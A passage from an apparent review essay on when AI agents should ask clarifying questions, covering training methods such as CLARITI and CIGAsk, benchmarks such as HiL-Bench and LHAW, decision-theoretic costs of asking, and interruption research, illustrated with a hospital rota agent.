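Answerable questions tended to ask for something users could see, copy or do, while unanswerable ones more often asked for an expert judgement, a prediction or a detail of the program's inner workings. In the ward example, "Which shifts did you change by hand last month?" is the answerable kind and "What is the optimal skill mix?" is the unanswerable kind. Ericsson and Simon would also expect the question about shifts to get the more reliable answer, because it asks about a specific event.

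A question from the right-hand column is sometimes worth asking. A senior developer might know the execution order, and an experienced head nurse might have a well-founded view of skill mix. To tell when, the agent needs some idea of what people in the user's job usually know, which is itself a kind of domain knowledge.

### Training a model to ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used both findings to train CLARITI, a question-writing model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It first learned from 3,000 examples. Then, in reinforcement learning on another 1,000 reports, it wrote sets of questions and received a reward for each set:

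reward = ¼ (new + varied + answerable + relevant)

The first score falls when the report already answers a question, and the second falls when questions repeat one another or would suit any report. The third is the share of questions that the full report answers, and the fourth is the average importance of the information the questions ask for. A set of questions that fails an early check gets no reward for the later ones, so the model can't get the answerability reward by asking what the user has already said.

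The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 reports from different software projects. The same coding agent did all the repairs, and a simulated user used the full report to answer the questions.

| Who wrote the questions | Successful repairs | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | – |

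CLARITI's questions led to 92 successful repairs and GPT-5's to 89, effectively a tie, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. About 37% of each model's questions were answerable, so CLARITI received roughly 1.1 useful answers per report and GPT-5 about 1.9. CLARITI probably matched GPT-5 because its questions were better targeted, with 26% about error information compared with 10% of GPT-5's. When one user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's internal spacing, which few users would know.

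Training without the reward for answerability cut successful repairs to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. Without the reward for relevance, the rate was 32%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues infer that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless material. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano had a similar share but still reached 29.6%.

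CLARITI, a small model, matched a much larger one here, but this doesn't show that skill at asking can replace knowledge. The researchers ran experiments to find out what information matters when an agent repairs software and built the findings into CLARITI's reward, so the model had some domain knowledge before it asked its first question. GPT-5 was still better at spotting gaps that only someone with a deep understanding of the code would see.

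The training also has a weakness that matters for local norms. It treats the full written report as everything the user knows, but a real user may know less than the report contains, or much more. Suppose researchers trained a rota agent the same way on ward managers' most complete written requests. If those requests never mentioned the pairing rule, the training would treat a question about it as unanswerable and lower the agent's reward, even though the manager could easily have answered it.

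## Is asking a general skill that carries over to new fields?

CLARITI's training required research specific to its field. If every field needed its own research, asking questions would not save anyone the work of supplying domain knowledge. It could save that work if a model that learned to ask in one field also asked well in others. Several teams have tested this by training a model on some kinds of task and evaluating it on others.

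### From databases to software and back

Elfeki and colleagues used HiL-Bench for training as well as testing. They trained one version of the open-weight model Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

During training, the model received 0.3 points for each question that targeted one of the task's gaps and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of each task, it also received points equal to the fraction of the gaps it had asked about, so asking about three out of four added 0.75. It received no points for solving the task.

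| Ask-F1 on the test tasks | Database tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 4% |
| After training on the other kind of task | 30% | 12% |
| After training on the same kind of task | 46% | 21% |

Training on the other kind of task therefore produced a little under half the gain of training on the same kind. Training on the same kind also raised the share of database tasks the model solved from 11% to 24%, and the share of programming tasks from 1% to 7%.

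The table suggests that help-seeking is only partly a general skill. More than half of the gain depended on which field the model had trained in, though the exact proportion is uncertain because there were only 30 test tasks of each kind. Elfeki and colleagues go further, calling the transfer their strongest evidence that help-seeking is "a general skill, not a domain-specific heuristic".

Some of the transfer may also have been a greater willingness to ask. Suppose 30% of a model's questions are relevant and it asks about 2% of the gaps. Its Ask-F1 is about 4%. If it asks nearly four times as many questions of the same quality, it covers 7.5% of the gaps and its Ask-F1 rises to 12%. The researchers describe the transfer gains as consistent, so the questions probably became better aimed too, but Ask-F1 doesn't separate the effect of better questions from that of more questions.

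The reward encouraged asking. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earned 0.3 points for the question and 0.25 for coverage, so a model could ask five irrelevant questions for each gap it found, more than most ward managers would tolerate, and still gain points overall.

The two fields are also close, because a database query is a small program. Qwen3 already knew a lot about both. Both sets of tasks used the same simulated human and the same rules about what counted as a gap, and every task had gaps. A model could have learned from either set that something is always missing and that narrow questions get answers. Both lessons would raise its score on the other set, but many real requests have nothing missing.

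### Exam questions with details removed

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, tested fields that are further apart. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and medical exam questions in which a language model had removed or blurred important details. Another model simulated the user and revealed a detail only when asked about it. Training penalised answering too early (−2) and asking questions that missed every removed detail (−0.8), and rewarded asking about all the removed details with up to 1 point.

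They then tested the model on new maths and medical questions, and on two datasets outside its training, one of graduate-level science questions and one of mixed reasoning puzzles.

| Before → after training | Got every missing detail before answering | Correct, with details missing | Correct, with complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 34% → 83% | 42% → 73% | 76% → 78% |
| Medicine | 1% → 56% | 29% → 65% | 65% → 94% |
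| Science (not in training) | 15% → 84% | 9% → 46% | 31% → 50% |
| Reasoning puzzles (not in training) | 30% → 63% | 44% → 61% | 51% → 76% |

The model became much more thorough in both new subjects, and it improved more in science than in either subject it had trained on. This is better evidence of transfer than HiL-Bench provides.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the model also got better at complete questions, where it had nothing to ask. In science, its accuracy with details missing was 29% of its accuracy on complete questions before training and 93% afterwards, so asking nearly closed the gap. For the puzzles, the ratio slipped from 86% to 80%. The model may have answered more puzzles correctly only because it had become better at puzzles. (These ratios are rough, since the researchers tested complete and incomplete questions under different procedures.)

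Some of the scores are surprisingly high. A companion model that Zhao and colleagues trained to correct false claims in a request got 99% of the complete medical questions right, compared with 94% for Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the same language model to assign rewards in training and to grade the tests, so the small models may have learned, in part, to give answers that judge would accept. But in a sample of 50 conversations with missing details, two other judges each agreed with it about the final answer 98% of the time.

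Training also made the model more likely to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of tasks, the original model went ahead without asking on every clear request, while the trained model did so on only 62.5% of them. Every system's score on this measure is a multiple of one eighth, so there were probably only eight clear requests.

When details are removed from an exam question, it is often obvious what is missing. In one of the paper's examples, the shortened question asks for a diagnosis "based on the ECG" but gives no ECG findings. Anyone who can read the question could ask for them. The full version also includes the patient's diabetes and high blood pressure, and asking about those would require some medical knowledge. The model had that knowledge before it was trained to ask questions, and it had presumably been trained on a good deal of science too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge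 lacking broad evidence outside maths and medicine.

### Learning when to ask and learning how

Li and colleagues distinguish knowing when to ask from knowing how to ask, and the two skills might not carry over equally well. Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards them separately. For knowing when to ask, the model gains 0.3 points if it asks about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. It gets no points for not asking about a clear question.

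For the second, the method measures how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(*y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(*y* | conversation without the reply)

Here *y* is the correct answer and P is the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to it. In one example, a user asks about a company's tax losses, and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user gives the year, which makes the right figure much more probable. The user only restates the question if the model asks "Could you provide more context?"

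Li and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with and without each reward and tested them on questions about financial reports:

| Rewards for asking | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Answer quality after asking (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87% | 26% | 0.77 |
| Only for how | 17% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Only for when | 76% | 17% | 0.70 |
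| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.66 |

The reward for when to ask changed how often the model asked far more than the reward for how to ask did, while the reward for how to ask seems to have made the questions more useful. The last column is only a rough guide, because each version of the model chose which questions to ask about, but a model can evidently learn one skill without much of the other. The habit of asking could plausibly carry over to a new field more easily than the ability to pick the question that matters there, since picking the right question depends more on the content of the field.

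CIGAsk doesn't test whether skill at asking carries over to new fields. Li and colleagues report that it "transfers across datasets", but they retrained the model on each dataset, so their result is about the training method. They did try the model on two collections of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on roughly 6% of the questions in one and 9% in the other, and when it had to answer directly, it did about as well as the original model. This shows that the training didn't make it ask constantly, but it doesn't show that its questions helped.

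Some direct evidence suggests that judgement about when to ask can carry over. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) describes a small model for systems that answer questions from a set of documents. The model was trained in four domains, including finance and government. In two new domains, banking and telecoms, it could still distinguish real ambiguity from ambiguity it could resolve itself. Larger models without this training asked too often. However, banking is close to finance, and the model had documents to consult.

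Training on a wider range of requests may help more. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed details from nearly 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and used the results to train a model with 27 billion parameters. Seven models without this training asked about fewer than 11% of underspecified requests, whereas the trained model drew out missing information for more than 88% of them. It also improved on two outside tests, one using booking dialogues and the other ambiguous factual questions.

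But the trained model learned from practice questions that a stronger model wrote after seeing which details were missing. Training taught the smaller model to favour the questions that recovered the most information. For the ward, somebody who already knew about the pairing rule would have to write the practice questions.

### Is there a general sense that something is missing?

A general skill of asking would be easier to explain if models had a single internal signal for missing information. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in six open-weight models in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model had enough information to answer a question, then applied the classifier unchanged to other datasets. They measured how often it would rate an unanswerable question as more likely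 to lack information than an answerable one, where 50% is chance.

Classifiers trained on maths problems with a missing quantity scored 77% to 97% on a different set of such problems. Classifiers trained on one set of questions about passages that lacked the answer scored 77% to 90% on another. But results for transfer between maths problems and passage questions depended on the model and on which of its layers the researchers used. With one choice of layer, scores ranged from 17% to 94%, so some classifiers tended to predict the opposite of the correct answer.

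The classifiers did worst in conversations where a user revealed the task one piece at a time. Most performed at or below chance at the layers where they had worked best on single questions. In 74% to 98% of conversations, they indicated that the model had enough information one or two turns before it did. A rota agent relying on them would stop asking questions just before the manager mentioned the new nurses.

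These results count against a single signal that works everywhere, at least in fairly small models. They don't rule out a general skill, because a model could work out by reasoning what information is missing, without such a signal. Zhao and colleagues' companion model, trained only on false claims, still obtained every missing detail in 81% of the conversations where it gave an answer.

Prompting models to ask a question when information seemed to be missing also didn't reliably improve their performance on tasks. Kamiński and colleagues triggered the prompts with new classifiers trained on conversations, and 74% to 88% of the prompts came when information really was missing. Even prompts based on the true labels gave success rates only slightly higher than the classifiers' prompts, so the researchers attribute most of the remaining problem to how models use the answers.

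### Asking more without any training

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave coding agents software problems with important details left out. A single agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 61.2% of them. Two agents running on the same model, one looking for missing information and the other writing the code, solved 69.4% without extra training. The pair asked less about simple problems than about complex ones.

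This agrees with Su and Cardie's finding that models detect far more ambiguity when judging it is a separate task. It also suggests another explanation for the transfer in HiL-Bench. Training on databases may have taught Qwen3 to apply its existing programming knowledge, rather than to ask questions in a way that would work without such knowledge. If so, the training would help less in a field where the model has little knowledge.

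*CONTRA* (2026) reports that even with the work divided, Edwards and Schuster's method often misses necessary questions because it lets the model decide whether to ask. CONTRA instead generates a wide range of possible questions and filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it did better than three other methods on all four coding agents tested. But these tests were all in programming, so they don't show how well either method would work in other fields.

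### What would support the strong claim?

All these experiments change how a model asks questions but not what it knows about the field. Testing the strong claim would require varying both.

Researchers could invent a field, with its own terms, methods and standards, so that no model could have read about it. They would train a model to ask clarifying questions in ordinary fields, then give it tasks in the invented one and let it question people who had learned that field. A second copy of the trained model would also get a textbook. If the copy without the textbook did as well as the other, without asking more questions than those people would tolerate, that would be good evidence for the strong claim. If it did better than a model not trained to ask, but worse than the copy with the textbook, that would show only that general skill at asking has some value in an unfamiliar field.

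A test of the middle claim could put a model in a familiar field but a new workplace. For example, a model trained on database and programming tasks could make rotas for wards whose local rules it had never seen, and we could compare it with a copy that had those rules in writing. HiL-Bench's transfer result is a step towards this, since Qwen3 knew about programming in general but had to ask about the particulars of each task. However, it scored 12% after training on databases, so its questions were very far from replacing a written list.

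The people answering would matter too, because unlike HiL-Bench's simulated human, they wouldn't have every answer. Li and colleagues trained a model with a weaker simulated user, whose answers were consistent with the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%, and its answers after asking were much worse. A model that learns to ask from reliable users may also learn to trust answers too much.

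Another reason to doubt that the present training would prepare a model for an unfamiliar field is that it discourages broad questions. HiL-Bench's simulated human treats them as irrelevant, so the model loses points for them during training, and CIGAsk's simulated user responds to vague questions by asking the model to be more specific. Someone who knows the field can easily do that, but an agent that has never heard of pairing rules may have nothing better to ask than "What would make you reject this rota?"

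## How should an agent weigh the cost of a question against the cost of a wrong guess?

An agent that can think only of vague questions still has to decide whether they are worth the manager's time. In decision theory, the value of information is the best result the agent can expect after hearing a reply minus the best it can expect if it acts now. (The earlier formula for V(q) also subtracted the cost of asking.) If the agent's probabilities are accurate, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the reply and hand in the rota it would have chosen anyway. It is zero if no reply would change that choice.

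A reply can therefore be informative and still be worth nothing. In the earlier pairing-rule example, an agent that thought the rule 10% likely would lose six minutes on average by ignoring it, so a correct answer was worth six minutes and would provide about 0.47 bits of information. Asking whether the manager prefers blue or yellow for night shifts would provide a full bit if the agent thought both equally likely, but a manager who barely cares about colours would gain almost nothing.

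Information gain is still a convenient training target because it doesn't require anyone to assign values to outcomes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for questions whose answers made the user's true goal more probable. They tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, where an agent given vague requests completed 15.4% of tasks without any questions. The agent completed 14.9% when the untrained model asked questions 4.2 times per task, and 17.8% when the trained model asked 1.3 times. With only 165 test tasks, these differences could be partly luck, but there is no sign that the untrained model's extra questions were worth asking.

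*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) penalizes models for each turn of conversation. Models talked to a simulated user with a vague request and ranked 15 candidate tasks by how likely the user was to mean them. The reward was 1.5 times a rank score, which ran from 0 to 1, minus 0.02 per turn, so moving the right task up one place offset the penalty for about five turns. Even so, GPT-5.4 stopped after one or two turns on average and ranked the right task first in only 13% to 25% of conversations, depending on the type of work. People in the same setting ranked it first in 48%. The models ran with little or no reasoning, which probably hurt their results. Qwen3.5-9B continued for six to eight turns and did about as well as GPT-5.4, so talking for longer wasn't enough either.

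### Do nothing, ask or act

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper from Microsoft, applied expected utility to office software that shares the initiative with its user. The example is LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. The expected utility of each option is

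EU(option) = p · u(option, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(option, not wanted)

The expected value of each option is a straight line when plotted against p, the probability that the user wants the action. Doing nothing is best when p is low, acting is best when p is high, and asking is typically best in between, because it is less annoying than an unwanted action and more useful than doing nothing for someone who wants help. The points where the lines cross give two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

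The pairing-rule example has the same structure, with thresholds at about 2% and 93% when a question took one minute. Horvitz points out that the utilities depend on context, such as how hard the user is concentrating on something else. If the manager is busy and would lose 10 minutes to a question, the range in which the agent should ask shrinks to 17–33%. If the manager would lose more than 12 minutes, the agent should never ask, and should apply the rule only if it thinks the rule is at least 20% likely.

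Several of Horvitz's 12 principles concern alternatives to asking. For example, software should make its poor guesses easy to reject, and when unsure it should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. A rota agent could similarly leave doubtful nights blank, which would give the manager some work but no interruption.

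LookOut's designers had built it around a single service, so it never had to work out what to ask about. The rota agent has to find the right question itself, and the manager may not know the answer.

### A newcomer and an informed agent

A simplified formula includes both difficulties:

net value of asking = p × h × a × L − c

Here p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, h is the chance that its question is about the information it lacks, and a is the chance that the manager can answer correctly. L is the loss that a correct answer would prevent, and c is the cost of asking. Because p, h and a are multiplied together, a question is worth little if any of them is close to zero.

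Suppose a wrong guess costs the manager two hours, and a question costs ten minutes, including the time the manager needs to get back into other work. One agent is a newcomer to nursing, and the other knows how wards usually run. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Newcomer | Informed agent | Newcomer, when the manager probably can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the guess is wrong (p) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
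| Chance the question hits the gap (h) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a correct answer (a) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss without asking | 72 min | 12 min | 72 min |
| Loss the question prevents, on average | 19.4 min | 8.6 min | 2.2 min |
| Net value of asking | +9.4 min | −1.4 min | −7.8 min |
| Expected loss after asking | 62.6 min | 13.4 min | 79.8 min |

The newcomer should ask, as the weak claim would predict. But even after asking, it expects to lose 62.6 minutes, over five times as much as an informed agent that asks nothing. Sending several questions at once wouldn't eliminate the difference. If each question had the same independent chance of success and took another ten minutes, the newcomer would do best to send three, and would still expect to lose 58 minutes. Even a single question that was certain to address what the newcomer didn't know would leave it expecting to lose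 17 minutes.

The informed agent's knowledge raises h from 0.3 to 0.8, so it asks much better questions, but also lowers p from 0.6 to 0.1, so it has less need to ask them. The fall in p has the bigger effect, so a question would take more time than it saves. The decision is close, though. The agent should ask if a question takes less than 8.6 minutes, or if a wrong guess wastes more than about 139 minutes.

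An agent may ask little because it underestimates its chance of being wrong, so asking little doesn't necessarily mean it knows a lot. The newcomer can act only on its own estimate of p. If it thought p was 10% when it was really 60%, it would value its question at 3.2 minutes, decide not to ask, and lose 72 minutes on average.

When the manager probably can't answer, the newcomer shouldn't ask, even though it needs help as much as before. It would do better to look elsewhere, perhaps in old rotas.

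The formula also assumes that wrong answers do no harm. If the agent instead believes everything the manager says, and a wrong answer always turns a good guess into a bad one, the informed agent's question prevents 8.6 minutes of loss on average and causes just as much (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 120). The agent would gain nothing even if asking took no time, because the manager is no more reliable than its own guess. The newcomer has fewer good guesses to spoil, so wrong answers lose it only 1.4 minutes on average.

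### What an interruption costs

Whether ten minutes is reasonable for a question that the manager can answer in seconds depends on how much an interruption disrupts other work. The best-known figure, which Gloria Mark of UC Irvine gave in a Gallup interview as 23 minutes and 15 seconds, is the average time before people went back to a task they had left, counting only tasks they resumed the same day. They usually did about two other things first. Popular accounts usually misdescribe this figure. A UC Irvine news item quoting Forbes, for example, says Mark found that it takes over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus".

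In *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) shadowed 24 employees of an IT and accounting services company and found a similar average gap of 25 minutes and 26 seconds before returning to interrupted work. The standard deviation was nearly 55 minutes, so some very long gaps must have pulled the average up. A ward manager who answers an agent's question, deals with two phone calls and then returns to the budget after 25 minutes hasn't lost 25 minutes of work.

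*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes a laboratory experiment on interruptions. Forty-eight people, mostly German students, played a personnel manager answering emails. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question about personnel or something else, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
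|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding the interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People worked faster when the supervisor kept interrupting them, and made no more errors, but they felt more stressed and frustrated. Mark and colleagues suggest that the participants hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose. They also wrote shorter emails, which may explain part of the time saved. If c counted only minutes, it would include the time spent answering the interruptions but not the extra stress. A 30-word email is also easy to resume, and a half-finished rota is probably much harder.

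Other experiments disagree. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports that interruptions made tasks take longer but had no effect on stress. In the more recent *Breaking the Flow*, Ma, Huang and Leach interrupted 20 university students during three programming tasks. On-screen messages from someone in authority significantly slowed students trying to understand code. Students said that interruptions in person were more stressful, but their wristbands recorded signs of less stress. An agent that asked people how much its questions bothered them might therefore get an unreliable answer.

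Estimates of recovery time after an interruption vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, a laboratory experiment with short computer tasks, found a delay of about half a second on the next step. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times for programmers of 10 to 15 minutes when fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes when working on architecture or security. *Interruption science as a research field*, a review, cites estimates that interruptions waste between 5% and 28% of working time.

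Ten minutes is therefore a defensible value for c, but not an established one. The newcomer should ask whenever c is below 19.4 minutes, so its decision doesn't depend much on the exact figure. The informed agent's cut-off of 8.6 minutes falls well within the range of estimates, so it could reasonably ask a manager who was already working on the rota but not one in the middle of something difficult. Programmers interviewed for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) similarly say that interruptions hurt most while they are still working out what a change involves.

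Figures on how often people are interrupted also need checking. In 2025, Microsoft reported that its users were interrupted every two minutes on average, or 275 times a day. According to its notes on method, both figures come from the 20% of users who received the most meeting invitations, emails and chats. The notes also state that the 275 covers 24 hours, but Axios, in *Welcome to the "infinite workday"* (2025), placed all 275 within office hours. Microsoft also counted every message as an interruption, whether or not anyone stopped work to read it.

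### Costs outside the formula

A manager who gets several pointless questions may start to ignore the agent or answer carelessly, which lowers a for every later question. If one bad question cut a from 0.9 to 0.8 for the newcomer's next ten questions, the manager would lose a further 22 minutes, more than twice the time lost to the question itself. People do seem to care how well an assistant times its interruptions. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* cites a study of 65 people in which a coding assistant that took account of what the user was doing reached 90% preference, against 47% for a persistent version. That study wasn't about clarifying questions, though. A good question might also increase trust, since a manager who is asked about newly qualified nurses on nights has some reason to think the agent understands the job.

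The agent may also have to wait for an answer. If the manager is busy on the ward and reads the question four hours later, asking takes ten minutes of the manager's time and delays the work by four hours. The delay hardly matters for next month's rota, but it matters a great deal if the agent is trying to replace someone who is off sick tonight. Delays can also disrupt the work of whoever needs the result. *Counting the Wait* (2026) treats a pause imposed by a computer system as a brief interruption and cites research showing that people work more slowly and make more errors after one.

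Finally, the person who answers may not be the one who benefits. Suppose the informed agent can ask a senior nurse instead of the manager. If it counts only the manager's time, it will ask, taking ten minutes of the nurse's time to save the manager 8.6. People already do many favours like this for colleagues. At the company that Mark and colleagues observed in 2005, about 17% of the stretches of work they analysed were "peripheral", which generally meant giving expertise or solving a problem for a colleague who was accountable for the result. When such work interrupted something else, another person had prompted it 80% of the time. An agent that can message everyone on a ward could add heavily to this load, even if no single question seemed to take much time.

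### When nobody can repair the mistake

In the examples so far, a bad rota wastes time that the manager can make up later. But if it leaves two inexperienced nurses alone with a patient whose condition suddenly worsens, the patient could die. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that makes a long series of decisions, any of which might cause irreparable harm. For each decision, it can act alone or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. Small risks add up quickly in this model, so an agent that is 99.9% safe each time has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand decisions safely.

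Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's answer in one situation is a fairly safe guide to similar ones. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action y in situation x, and let m(x) be what the mentor would do in x. Then for any situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

where K is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. Borrowing the mentor's action from a nearby situation adds little risk, but borrowing it from a distant one may add a lot.

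Even with this assumption, the agent must in general keep asking. Plaut and colleagues prove that if its questions become an ever smaller share of its decisions, in the worst case it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor would always have avoided one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, and the agent cannot infer the right action in one group from the right action in another. It never asks about most of the groups, so it has to guess in them and is often wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but there are enough of them to make a catastrophe nearly certain.

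If every pair of nurses on a ward had its own reason for sharing or not sharing shifts, learning about one pair wouldn't help with the next. A rule about newly qualified nurses is much easier to learn, because the same answer also covers the new nurses who arrive in September.

The agent's questions can become rare if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by VC or Littlestone dimension, which limit how many different patterns of decisions a class can produce. For such classes, they give an algorithm whose rate of asking and extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero. The agent mostly follows policies that fit the mentor's past answers and checks with the mentor at random from time to time. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which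 the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

Questions may take a very long time to become rare, however. If n numbers describe each situation, the proven upper limit on questions over T decisions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million decisions is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. An agent might need far fewer in practice, but a ward manager makes only about a dozen rotas a year.

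*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must do a job well besides avoiding disaster. In one example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying things cannot tell which is which. With a mentor to ask, and similar assumptions about what is learnable, an agent can come to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The mentor need not be perfect, but if the mentor is a ward manager with bad habits, the agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as someone with those habits.

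This later proof supports the strong claim less than it might seem to, because its assumptions supply much of what a newcomer lacks, even though the agent starts with no prior knowledge of its environment. The agent chooses from a class of policies that includes or closely matches the mentor's, and it has a measure of distance under which similar situations call for similar actions. A rota agent that compared nights only by the number of staff would treat a night with two new nurses as familiar and wouldn't ask about it, so whoever designs the measure has to know that experience matters. The mentor is also always available and demonstrates the action instead of explaining it, so the agent doesn't have to find the right question and the mentor doesn't have to put a standard into words. In the simplified formula, that would make both h and a equal to 1.

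## How many questions should an agent ask, and when?

A request for a rota usually leaves out several details, so an agent has to decide whether to ask questions and when to stop. Timing also matters, because an answer may be less useful once the agent has built half the rota on a wrong guess. Researchers have begun to measure how the number and timing of questions affect results, mostly with simulated users.

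### Gains per question

*LHAW* is a benchmark from Scale AI and also a method for making incomplete tasks out of complete ones. A language model picks out pieces of information in a task and sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs (such as which file to use) and context, a category that covers domain knowledge, jargon and business rules. It ranks the pieces by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

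so that the developers can remove details that matter and that an agent can't easily guess. In one payroll task, they took out the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. They then ran agents on each altered task several times to see whether the missing piece really caused failures. The benchmark has 285 of these tasks, covering office work, code repair and the use of online tools.

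Four of the models tested got these results on the online-tool tasks, where success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Success without asking | Success when able to ask | Runs in which it asked | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
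| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The last column divides each model's gain by the total number of questions it asked. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

A high gain per question is a poor target, though, because an agent can raise its average by asking only when the answer is obviously worth having. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model on any of the three sets (0.24), but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained less than five points. In code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. A better test for the manager is whether the next question would help enough to justify asking it.

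One of LHAW's experiments shows roughly how much extra questions help. When told that the user was a busy executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and the answers raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points. With the original instructions, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. So the first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, the next 62 about 0.11, and the last 80 only about 0.03. LHAW doesn't weigh these gains against the user's time, so it doesn't show where in that range an agent should stop asking.

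It also offers little evidence about missing domain knowledge. Judging by the scores, only about a dozen of the online-tool tasks lacked context, and the models solved 75% to 92% of them without asking questions. Allowing questions changed the result by one or two tasks at most. The models could evidently recall or infer most of the context the developers had removed.

### Early and late answers

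In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 84 LHAW tasks and supplied the missing information themselves, so the results didn't depend on how well agents asked for it. In more than 6,000 runs, they compared agents that had full instructions, agents that never got the missing detail, and agents that received it partway through in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They set the message's timing as a percentage of the number of actions the model took when it had full instructions.

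They expected an answer to lose value as the agent committed itself. If V(t) is the value of the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information, then

V(t) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(t))

This assumes that the agent can't undo its work. A rota agent could start again at any time before the manager publishes the rota. A late answer would then waste computing time but wouldn't make the rota worse, provided the agent noticed that it needed to start again.

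The clearest effects came from the online-tool tasks. The table gives the share of cases, each a pairing of a task with a model, in which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| What was missing | Cases | Never supplied | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
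| Input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Context | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

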